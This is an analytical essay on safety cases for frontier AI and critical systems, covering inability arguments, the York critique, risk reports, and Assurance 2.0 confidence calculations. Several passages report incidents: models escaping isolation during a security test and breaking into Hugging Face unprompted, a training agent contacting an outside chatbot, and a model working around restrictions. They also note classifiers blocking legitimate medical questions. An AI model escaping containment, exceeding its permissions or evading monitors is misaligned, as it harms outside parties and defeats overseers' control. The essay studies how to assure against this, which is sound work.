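The template improved on what developers were publishing. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies reported test results, some of them rather strong, but usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. The template requires developers to write down that explanation, which exposes its assumptions. It assumes that the list of risk models is complete, that the proxy task is easier than the real attack, that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, and that the model is not holding back. If the proxy task were not easier, a model could fail it and still carry out the real attack.

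The number of attempts matters more than one might expect. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2 per cent. Testers who make ten attempts have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success, and might report that the model can't do the task. A criminal who makes 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The testers' result therefore supports their claim only if they tried about as hard as an attacker would, and attackers can try harder each year as attempts get cheaper.

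Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at York, found a gap in the template. One of its claims, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. Adelard's rules for the notation allow an author to leave out the argument when the step is obvious, but the objection still seems right. This step is far from obvious, because a model that fails a set of tests might still be able to carry out an attack that nobody has thought of.

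### How far models have outgrown the argument

The template is now mostly of historical interest for the strongest models. Biology was the first field in which developers stopped arguing that their models lacked dangerous abilities. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all switched within a few months in 2025 to saying that their models might have such abilities and that safeguards prevented misuse.

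In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told them to attack it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer using the 2024 template would have had to argue that its model lacked an ability almost identical to this one.

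An inability argument can still work for a small model, or for a narrow claim about a task the model has never come close to completing. But it will eventually stop holding, and the developer has to find out when it does. The change also affects companies that don't use AI. A water company that once assumed only a skilled team could break into its pumps now depends partly on how well a few developers prevent misuse of their models.

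An argument that relies on safeguards needs different evidence from one that relies on a model's inability to do harm. A model's failure on a proxy task is some evidence that it lacks the ability, but a safeguard that blocks 1,000 known attacks may fail against the next one, because attackers keep looking for one that works. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew how to assure future systems with more dangerous abilities, and called for new techniques and for regulators who could review the results.

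### What developers do now

OpenAI has gone furthest in adopting the term "safety case". Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

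OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, applies the idea to a model's life from training to release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report on the document. "Alignment" means that the model behaves as its developers intend, and "classifiers" are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions.

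| Stage | Where the model works | What the safety argument mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated training and test environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

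The safety argument therefore changes between research and internal use. During research, OpenAI doesn't think it can rely on alignment alone, so it has to show that the model can't escape. By the time staff use the model, it can reach the internet, so OpenAI has to show that the model behaves well.

An incident on 20 September tested part of the research argument. An agent in training used a badly configured address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this alert had top priority, the incident supported the claim about detection but not the one about response. OpenAI now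 has a useful central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but most of the delay in September came before anyone acted to stop the work. A safety case would therefore need evidence about how quickly people decide to act.

Most of the people who judge these arguments work for OpenAI. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

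Anthropic began with hypothetical examples. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* suggested having one team deliberately build a model that misbehaves in particular circumstances, to see whether another team's tests catch it. This resembles giving control room operators faulty recommendations in a simulator, and is one of the few ways to find out whether a test for bad behaviour works. Anthropic later published risk reports on real models. A pilot report in October 2025 covered sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the reasoning.

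Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She concludes that outsiders should spend less effort auditing those claims and more on producing their own evidence, in enough detail for readers to reach their own conclusions. Her employer does this kind of work, so she has an interest in more of it, but her point about vagueness is easy to check, since a claim like "Our safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk" is no more testable than "the tool is reliable".

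### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier. Evaluators also couldn't see how the company used the model internally or whether its monitoring covered every use. OpenAI has since begun to let evaluators work inside the company.

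As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic pledged to have independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising to do the same.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a narrower arrangement, in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, have access within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Two of the four have described their terms:

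- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would be able to detect it. Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will look at how well those tests pick up deception, manipulation and the exploitation of loopholes in training.

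Safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the four evaluators are credible.

An evaluator who sees only a selection of records can prove that a problem exists by finding one, but to support the claim that there is no serious problem, they would need to know what the selection left out. Apollo has already used its right to describe the limits on its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. That is still better than what happened on the Nimrod,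 where the independent adviser signed without reading the reports, because readers will at least know how far they can rely on Apollo's findings.

### The critique from York: a case that begins at release

Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that the safety argument comes too late. In the research they reviewed, a developer trains a model, tests it, finds no unacceptable behaviour and then argues that it is safe to release. In aviation, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because of particular decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing.

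A safety case as Feakins and colleagues define it would start before training. The developer might decide not to use a design that makes a model more capable but hides its reasoning, or might limit the information about weapons in the training data. The argument would include those decisions and the reasons for them, then cover tests, safeguards, monitoring after release and eventually the model's retirement. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting the work into separate documents, such as a "pretraining safety case", because a choice at one stage affects the hazards at the next. They also reject the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weaker models. A more capable and less transparent model probably needs a more careful organisation around it.

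They sketch an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the top goal that the model does not lead to a catastrophe. They work through two hazards: that the model deceives its developers about its aims, and that it helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. If the training data are too large for the developer to remove everything about weapons, the developer trains the model to refuse to help make them, adds a second kind of training because the first is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. A named person then accepts that risk or funds more work.

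Events in 2026 support the complaint about timing. The main cause of the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a safety case about release would not have covered it. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on deployment, but they had also said that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training.

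The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear from its design, but nobody can work out a model's abilities from its training data. However carefully the developer worked beforehand, a model's safety case will therefore have to rely more on tests after training than aviation safety cases rely on testing. The York sketch takes its evidence from published research on various models, so it shows what an argument could look like but not that any developer could complete one.

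Their way of deciding when to stop also has a problem. They note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite, and rely on the ALARP test to keep the assessment manageable. But if the harm is infinite, no effort is grossly disproportionate under that test. Somebody would have to put a finite value on the harm, or agree on a maximum probability, before the test could be used to decide when to stop.

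### Greenblatt's objection and the replies

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt objects to asking for a safety case at all. He argues that researchers who have to explain why a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. The problem is worse because the company wants to look good and very likely wouldn't stop if the argument failed. Leveson made a similar objection to safety cases in other industries.

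Greenblatt proposes that developers publish a risk report with the strongest evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and cases where the evidence is too weak to rule out a risk. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the report, check the redactions and say whether they had seen enough to judge it. The report would not have to state how large the risk is.

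The best argument against Greenblatt's proposal, which he also sets out, is about the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk will probably be scarce, and the companies control most of it. If developers must demonstrate safety, they should wait when evidence is scarce, but if everyone is merely looking for signs of danger, the scarcity seems like permission to go ahead.

He accepts that developers should bear the burden, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases. He doubts that "their safety case is poor" would be enough to make anyone act. He would let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it. He also wants developers to say when they can no longer make a convincing one.

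OpenAI's decisions in 2026 partly support both sides. It stopped some of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face incident and the first signs of Astra's abilities, and paused again after the breach in September. So the company responded to evidence of danger, as Greenblatt would predict. But it also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, which is close to accepting the burden of proof.

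One reader replied to Greenblatt that a new name wouldn't change much, because a researcher who would leave an alarming result out of a safety case has the same reasons to leave it out of a risk report. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies to bad safety cases. That is true of the method they describe, but much of the practice they criticise is what Greenblatt objects to.

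Writing the argument can also reveal a gap. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of opinions, one contributor says that thinking about a comprehensive safety case led them to conclude that developers will need a variety of AI models whose faults are not correlated. Correlated faults are also the problem in the energy network with three forecasting tools on one cloud. If a developer uses one model to monitor another and both learned the same bad habit, the monitor may miss the behaviour it is there to catch. This is a practical concern because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

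Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers find more problems when they write a safety case or when they write a risk report. A risk report looks better suited to questions where experts disagree about what the dangers are. It is less useful to a hospital deciding whether to use a system, because the hospital needs a claim it can accept or reject.

### What a hospital or network still has to show

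Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, including each patient's list of medicines. The most important hazard is an error in the list that is hard to notice. For example, a doctor stops a patient's blood thinner and notes this on page 40 of the record, but the letter still lists it as a medicine to take.

The developer's safety case would probably not mention anything like this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks, and Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". A model could harm a patient every week and still satisfy an excellent safety case of this kind, because the top claim does not cover letters.

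Unlike the developer, the hospital can choose a single use for the model. It can limit the model to adult patients on certain wards and to records below a certain length, and let it write drafts but not change the record or send anything. These limits give the model an operational design domain, so the usual methods start to work again. The hospital can list hazards, set a pass mark and test the model on the hospital's past records.

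Suppose pharmacists check 300 drafts and find no dangerous error in the medicines. By the rule of three, up to 1 per cent of drafts could still contain one. A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year could then produce up to 200 dangerous drafts a year. If doctors catch nine out of ten, up to 20 would reach patients. Checking 3,000 drafts without finding an error would lower that limit to two, provided the doctors stay as alert in the second year as they were in the first month. To check that they do, the hospital could insert known errors into occasional drafts, count how many the doctors notice, and remove the rest before the letters go out.

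The developer's safeguards can themselves be a hazard. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons may also block a doctor's question about a patient with anthrax, and one that blocks help with hacking may stop a network company's engineers from investigating a flaw in their own control software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security specialists fuller access. A hospital or network company that relies on a model should test the unusual questions it might need to ask in an emergency, and know what staff will do if the model refuses. It should repeat the test after each update, since the developer may tighten a safeguard for good reasons unrelated to how the hospital or company uses the model.

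The developer's knowledge of the model still matters, especially if the model acts as an agent. A hospital can't find out for itself whether a model tends to work around restrictions, as OpenAI's did with the scanner. It should ask for that evidence as it would from any supplier, and treat it as one branch of a larger argument, roughly as the BIG argument treats general-purpose models. The hospital should also rely on the developer's evidence no more than necessary. If the model can only write drafts, the hospital needs to show that the permissions work, which its own engineers can test. If the model can change prescriptions, the hospital is relying on the developer's evidence that it will behave as intended, and developers are still working out what that evidence should be for the strongest models.

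## Assurance 2.0: how much confidence an argument can justify

A hospital that relies on a developer's evidence about a model will always have some doubt, as will a network company that relies on its operators to catch a model's mistakes. Someone has to decide when the doubt is small enough. Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI International, have proposed a stricter kind of assurance case to support that decision. They wrote in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), that assurance cases had served traditional systems well but were "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

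The aim of Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible" confidence, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. Confidence is indefeasible when people have looked for credible doubts so thoroughly that they expect no new information to change the decision. Doubts may remain, but someone must have named them and shown that they are too small to matter.

### A reason for every step

In Assurance 2.0, an author builds the argument from the five building blocks of CAE, which include decomposition and substitution. Each step should be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, argue that a step whose sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion either is fallacious or lacks a sub-claim. The argument's author supplies the missing condition as a "side-claim", such as the assumption that the balancing tool's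 hazard list is complete.

Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The author first makes a "measured" claim about what somebody observed, such as that operators rejected every faulty recommendation in ten simulator sessions. The author then makes a "useful" claim about what this means for the service, such as that operators reject faulty recommendations on ordinary nights. Moving from the first claim to the second requires a theory, which is a written explanation of why this kind of measurement supports this kind of conclusion. Engineers can reuse a good theory in many cases, and Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines.

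The classic example of a bad step from measured to useful comes from the Second World War. American bombers were returning with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, which suggested armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the figures covered only the aircraft that had come back. Bombers hit in the engines were less likely to return, so the engines needed the armour. A network company could make the same mistake with its log of rejected recommendations, because the log contains only the errors that an operator noticed.

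### One claim and three defeaters

The claim "Operators will notice and correct a bad recommendation from the AI" is too vague to test. A more precise version for the balancing tool might be "When the tool recommends a change that would leave less than 1,000 megawatts of reserve, an operator rejects it before it takes effect, at least 99 times in 100." The company's evidence is the ten simulator sessions.

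A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers attach it to the part of the argument they doubt. Until someone resolves it, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. Here are three defeaters for the operator claim, with invented figures.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
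| After months of good recommendations, operators accept them without looking | Operators reject all of 300 faulty recommendations that the company slips into ordinary shifts, while a separate program stops any they accept from taking effect | Real faults may be harder to spot than the inserted ones |
| Operators cannot see the fault, because their screen uses the same frozen weather feed as the tool | Sessions with a frozen feed, after the company adds the age of the data and a second weather source to the screen | Both sources could be wrong in the same way |
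| On a stormy evening, operators notice the fault too late | Response times in a simulation of the busiest evening on record, with all its alarms and telephone calls | A future storm could be worse |

The first defeater attacks the inference from simulator sessions to ordinary nights. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighing evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure, which comes from wartime codebreaking, is:

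weight = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)]

Suppose alert operators have a 90 per cent chance of passing all ten simulator sessions. Operators who have stopped paying attention on ordinary nights might still have an 80 per cent chance, because they concentrate when they know they are being tested. The ratio is only 1.1, so someone who was 50 per cent confident in the claim beforehand should be 53 per cent confident afterwards. If the company had run the ten tests without warning, the results would look identical in a report, but the inattentive operators might have had a 10 per cent chance of passing. The ratio would then be 9, and the same person should be 90 per cent confident.

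The second defeater is correct if nothing on the screen shows how old the data are. Bloomfield and Rushby would call it "sustained", and the company has to change the tool before it can repair the argument. The company keeps the defeater on file with a description of the change, so a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

The third might be partly right. If operators in the storm simulation rejected only 46 of 50 faulty recommendations in time, the company could add staff, claim less, or make every recommendation lapse unless an operator confirms it. The last option would protect the network from bad advice that nobody had time to read, but the operators would still have to decide what to do instead.

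Bloomfield and Rushby also have rules for the doubts in the last column. If a single doubt poses too much risk, the company has to deal with it. Minor doubts are acceptable only if they stay minor when added together, so a hundred of the same sort might be too many even though ten might be fine.

It is harder to know when the search for defeaters has been thorough enough. The Nimrod team had few doubts because it barely looked for reasons to doubt, and it would probably have said that no new information could change its mind. Recording defeaters makes a superficial search easier to notice, but a long list of trivial ones could make such a search look thorough.

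Barrett, Fox and colleagues found another difficulty in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), when they applied the method to the UK template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. A developer cannot list attacks that nobody has thought of, so it relies on monitoring to catch them after release. The monitoring might be too slow. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from this residual doubt, but nobody can estimate the risk from an unknown attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into recovering from such attacks.

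### Ten claims at 95 per cent

Suppose the safety of the balancing tool depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and the company is 95 per cent confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, its confidence in all ten should be:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the company does not know whether they are independent, it can add up the doubts:

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

This is a lower bound, which applies if no two sub-claims would be false together. If a single hidden problem would make all ten false at once, and they could not be false otherwise, confidence in the whole would be 95 per cent. The company therefore knows only that the answer lies between 50 and 95 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten, it would need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues found a similar requirement for one small part of the cyberattack argument, where seven components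 each needed about 99.3 per cent, which they thought would be extremely difficult to achieve.

Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations, but no longer do so for general use, because the result for the top claim of a large case is always very low and hardly depends on how good the argument is. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), they instead choose the calculation according to why a claim has several sub-claims. The table shows the results for three sub-claims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

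| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a different, equally important situation | Average | 85% |
| The strongest already covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
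| Each supports the same claim by an independent method | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of row matters more than small errors in the three estimates, and people have to make it by judgement. An author who wanted a high number could describe three similar tests as independent methods.

The rows also measure different things. If ten hazards are each at 95 per cent, their average is 95 per cent, which is roughly the share of the total concern that the company has dealt with, but the chance that it has dealt with all ten could be 60 per cent.

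The last row has another oddity. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent, which combine to 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by 90 per cent, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5 per cent. That is less than testing alone gave, so a company could lower its score by collecting more evidence.

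### The case against the numbers

The best-known criticism is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, in which the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. They knew of little evidence that ordinary safety engineers would get trustworthy results from any of the methods. The methods' inventors had mostly offered an example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment. When Graydon and Holloway changed the inventors' own examples, they could get an implausible result from every method.

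In one example, the claim that a system was safe depended on having a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in that list from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. In another, 19 strong sub-claims hid one very weak one. Splitting a claim could also change the overall confidence. Averaging one sub-claim at 95 per cent with another at 50 gives 72.5 per cent, but dividing the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95, raises the average to 90.9.

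Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods use one calculation to try to assess both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted every step as sound, so they would not calculate it for an argument whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. If they did, their method would give 0.009 per cent. They call the splitting example contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole.

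This is a good answer to the hazard-list example, where the new method behaves as it should. It is less convincing when reviewers think a hazard list is 70 per cent likely to be complete, because someone must decide whether that counts as "true" before the calculation starts. Graydon and Holloway's main complaint still stands, because handling their examples correctly does not show that two teams would reach similar numbers for the same system, or that systems with high numbers have fewer accidents.

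Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also cite the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers worried about seals in cold weather while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger. They now recommend numbers mainly for comparing two arguments about the same system or finding the weakest part of an argument, which seems a sensible limit.

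People who work on assurance cases appear to want to rely on numbers even less. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for a 2025 study. The participants most often judged a case through review by colleagues, a search for defeaters and comparison with a checklist. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". Interviews cannot show whether the participants' methods find more faults than numerical ones, but engineers are unlikely to make much careful use of a method they distrust.

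One recent proposal tries to keep ignorance separate from disagreement. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, replace the single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, they are usually:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

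disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

If 50 tests support the operator claim and 50 contradict it, uncertainty is about 0.02. If nobody has run any tests, it is 1. A single figure of 50 per cent would be the same in both cases, even though the company should redesign the screen in the first and start testing in the second. Herd and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on a simple example, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate.

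### Why critical systems need so much more evidence

A writing assistant that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses may be good enough for most people. The balancing tool makes a recommendation every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, so the same error rate would produce about 105 dangerous ones. If operators caught 99 per cent of them, about one a year would still get through. To allow only one a century, the company would need to add a safeguard that caught 99 per cent of what the operators missed, and to show that the safeguard did not fail on the same occasions as the operators.

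Aviation sets an even higher standard. Failures that would prevent a commercial aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all you know about a system is that it has run for a given time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50 per cent. Establishing even that 50 per cent chance for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

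*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that a developer cannot get from everyday reliability to this level by trying harder with the same methods. Aircraft engineers rely on knowing how the system works and checking it against a specification. No modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of that check. The accidents have come from errors in the specification itself, as with the Boeing 737 Max, whose designers did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.

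Engineers can't make the check properly for a learned model either, because they don't know in enough detail how the model works. Bloomfield and Rushby think random testing and red teaming give very low confidence by comparison. They suggest surrounding the model with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly, such as the program that enforces the balancing tool's minimum reserve.

### What a clean record needs beside it

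Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of combining a failure-free record with what engineers knew beforehand. Suppose they are confident to degree θ, before any testing, that a piece of software has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let *x* be the chance that it would still get through the test without failing. Once it has passed, the chance that it will run without failure for another ten times as long is:

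[θ + (1 − θ)x¹¹] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)x]

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses whichever value gives the worst answer. The table shows the results.

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Chance of running as long again | Chance of running ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | At least 98.7% | At least 96.4% |
| 50% | At least 82.8% | At least 59.6% |

Most of the confidence comes from the prior. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure that there is no dangerous fault is already at least 95 per cent sure that the software will run for any given period without failure, and the test adds only a little. The method therefore needs a good reason for the prior, from the design, the analysis of the code or experience with similar software, because otherwise 95 per cent is a hopeful guess. The test conditions also have to resemble real use, someone has to notice any failure that occurs, and the software must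 stay the same.

These conditions are hard to meet for AI. Few people could justify 95 per cent confidence that a large model has no dangerous fault, and a supplier that updates the model every month keeps interrupting its operating record. The prior can be more modest, such as the example in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) of 90 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophic failure from an unsafe state is below 0.001. The method then assumes the worst about whatever the prior leaves unspecified. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the mathematics for predicting future operation without failure.

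Test results may also be related to one another. If a company runs 1,000 simulations of nearly the same calm evening, an unreliable tool could pass them all. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to account for this possibility in a worst-case analysis.

A developer does not need to justify confidence in a system's whole lifetime before it enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an approach in which the developer justifies the first few months of service with a few aircraft, then uses that experience to justify the next period. For aviation software, this could reduce the required testing to about 10,000 hours. A network company could introduce the balancing tool in the same way, starting with one region in mild weather.

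### Letting a model write or review the case

Researchers have tried using language models for some of the work on large assurance cases. Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers of assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, after turning established review criteria into explicit rules. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, though a coherent and informative review can still miss the most dangerous fault in a case. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to help the author.

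A model that writes the argument can produce a convincing paragraph for any claim, including a false one, so readers can no longer count on awkward prose to show that the author had little to say. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes letting a model draft the argument while a conventional program decides what may enter the official record. The program rejects any claim not linked to approved evidence, unless the draft marks it as an assumption for a person to approve. It also records which model, instructions and sources produced each part.

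This would stop a model from inventing a simulator report, but not from citing a real one for more than it shows. The claim "Operators reliably reject faulty recommendations on ordinary nights" could pass with a link to the ten announced sessions, because the program checks that the evidence exists and comes from an approved source, not that the conclusion follows. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking claims to evidence does not guarantee that the claims are correct, and supports the design with worked examples, not a trial.

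Barrett and colleagues go further and have language models estimate the probabilities. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider each other's reasoning and revise their estimates. Their panel includes only models so that outsiders can repeat the exercise, which is difficult with human experts. But repeating it would reproduce any errors the models share.

Models seem better suited to looking for defeaters. An engineer can dismiss an unfounded doubt about the operator claim in a few minutes, but an unfounded reassurance could end up in the safety case. The company can also test a model in this role much as it tests its operators, and it should give human reviewers the same test. It could take a sound assurance case, insert 50 known faults, such as a missing hazard or a simulator report cited for the wrong version of the tool, and count how many each reviewer or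 model finds.
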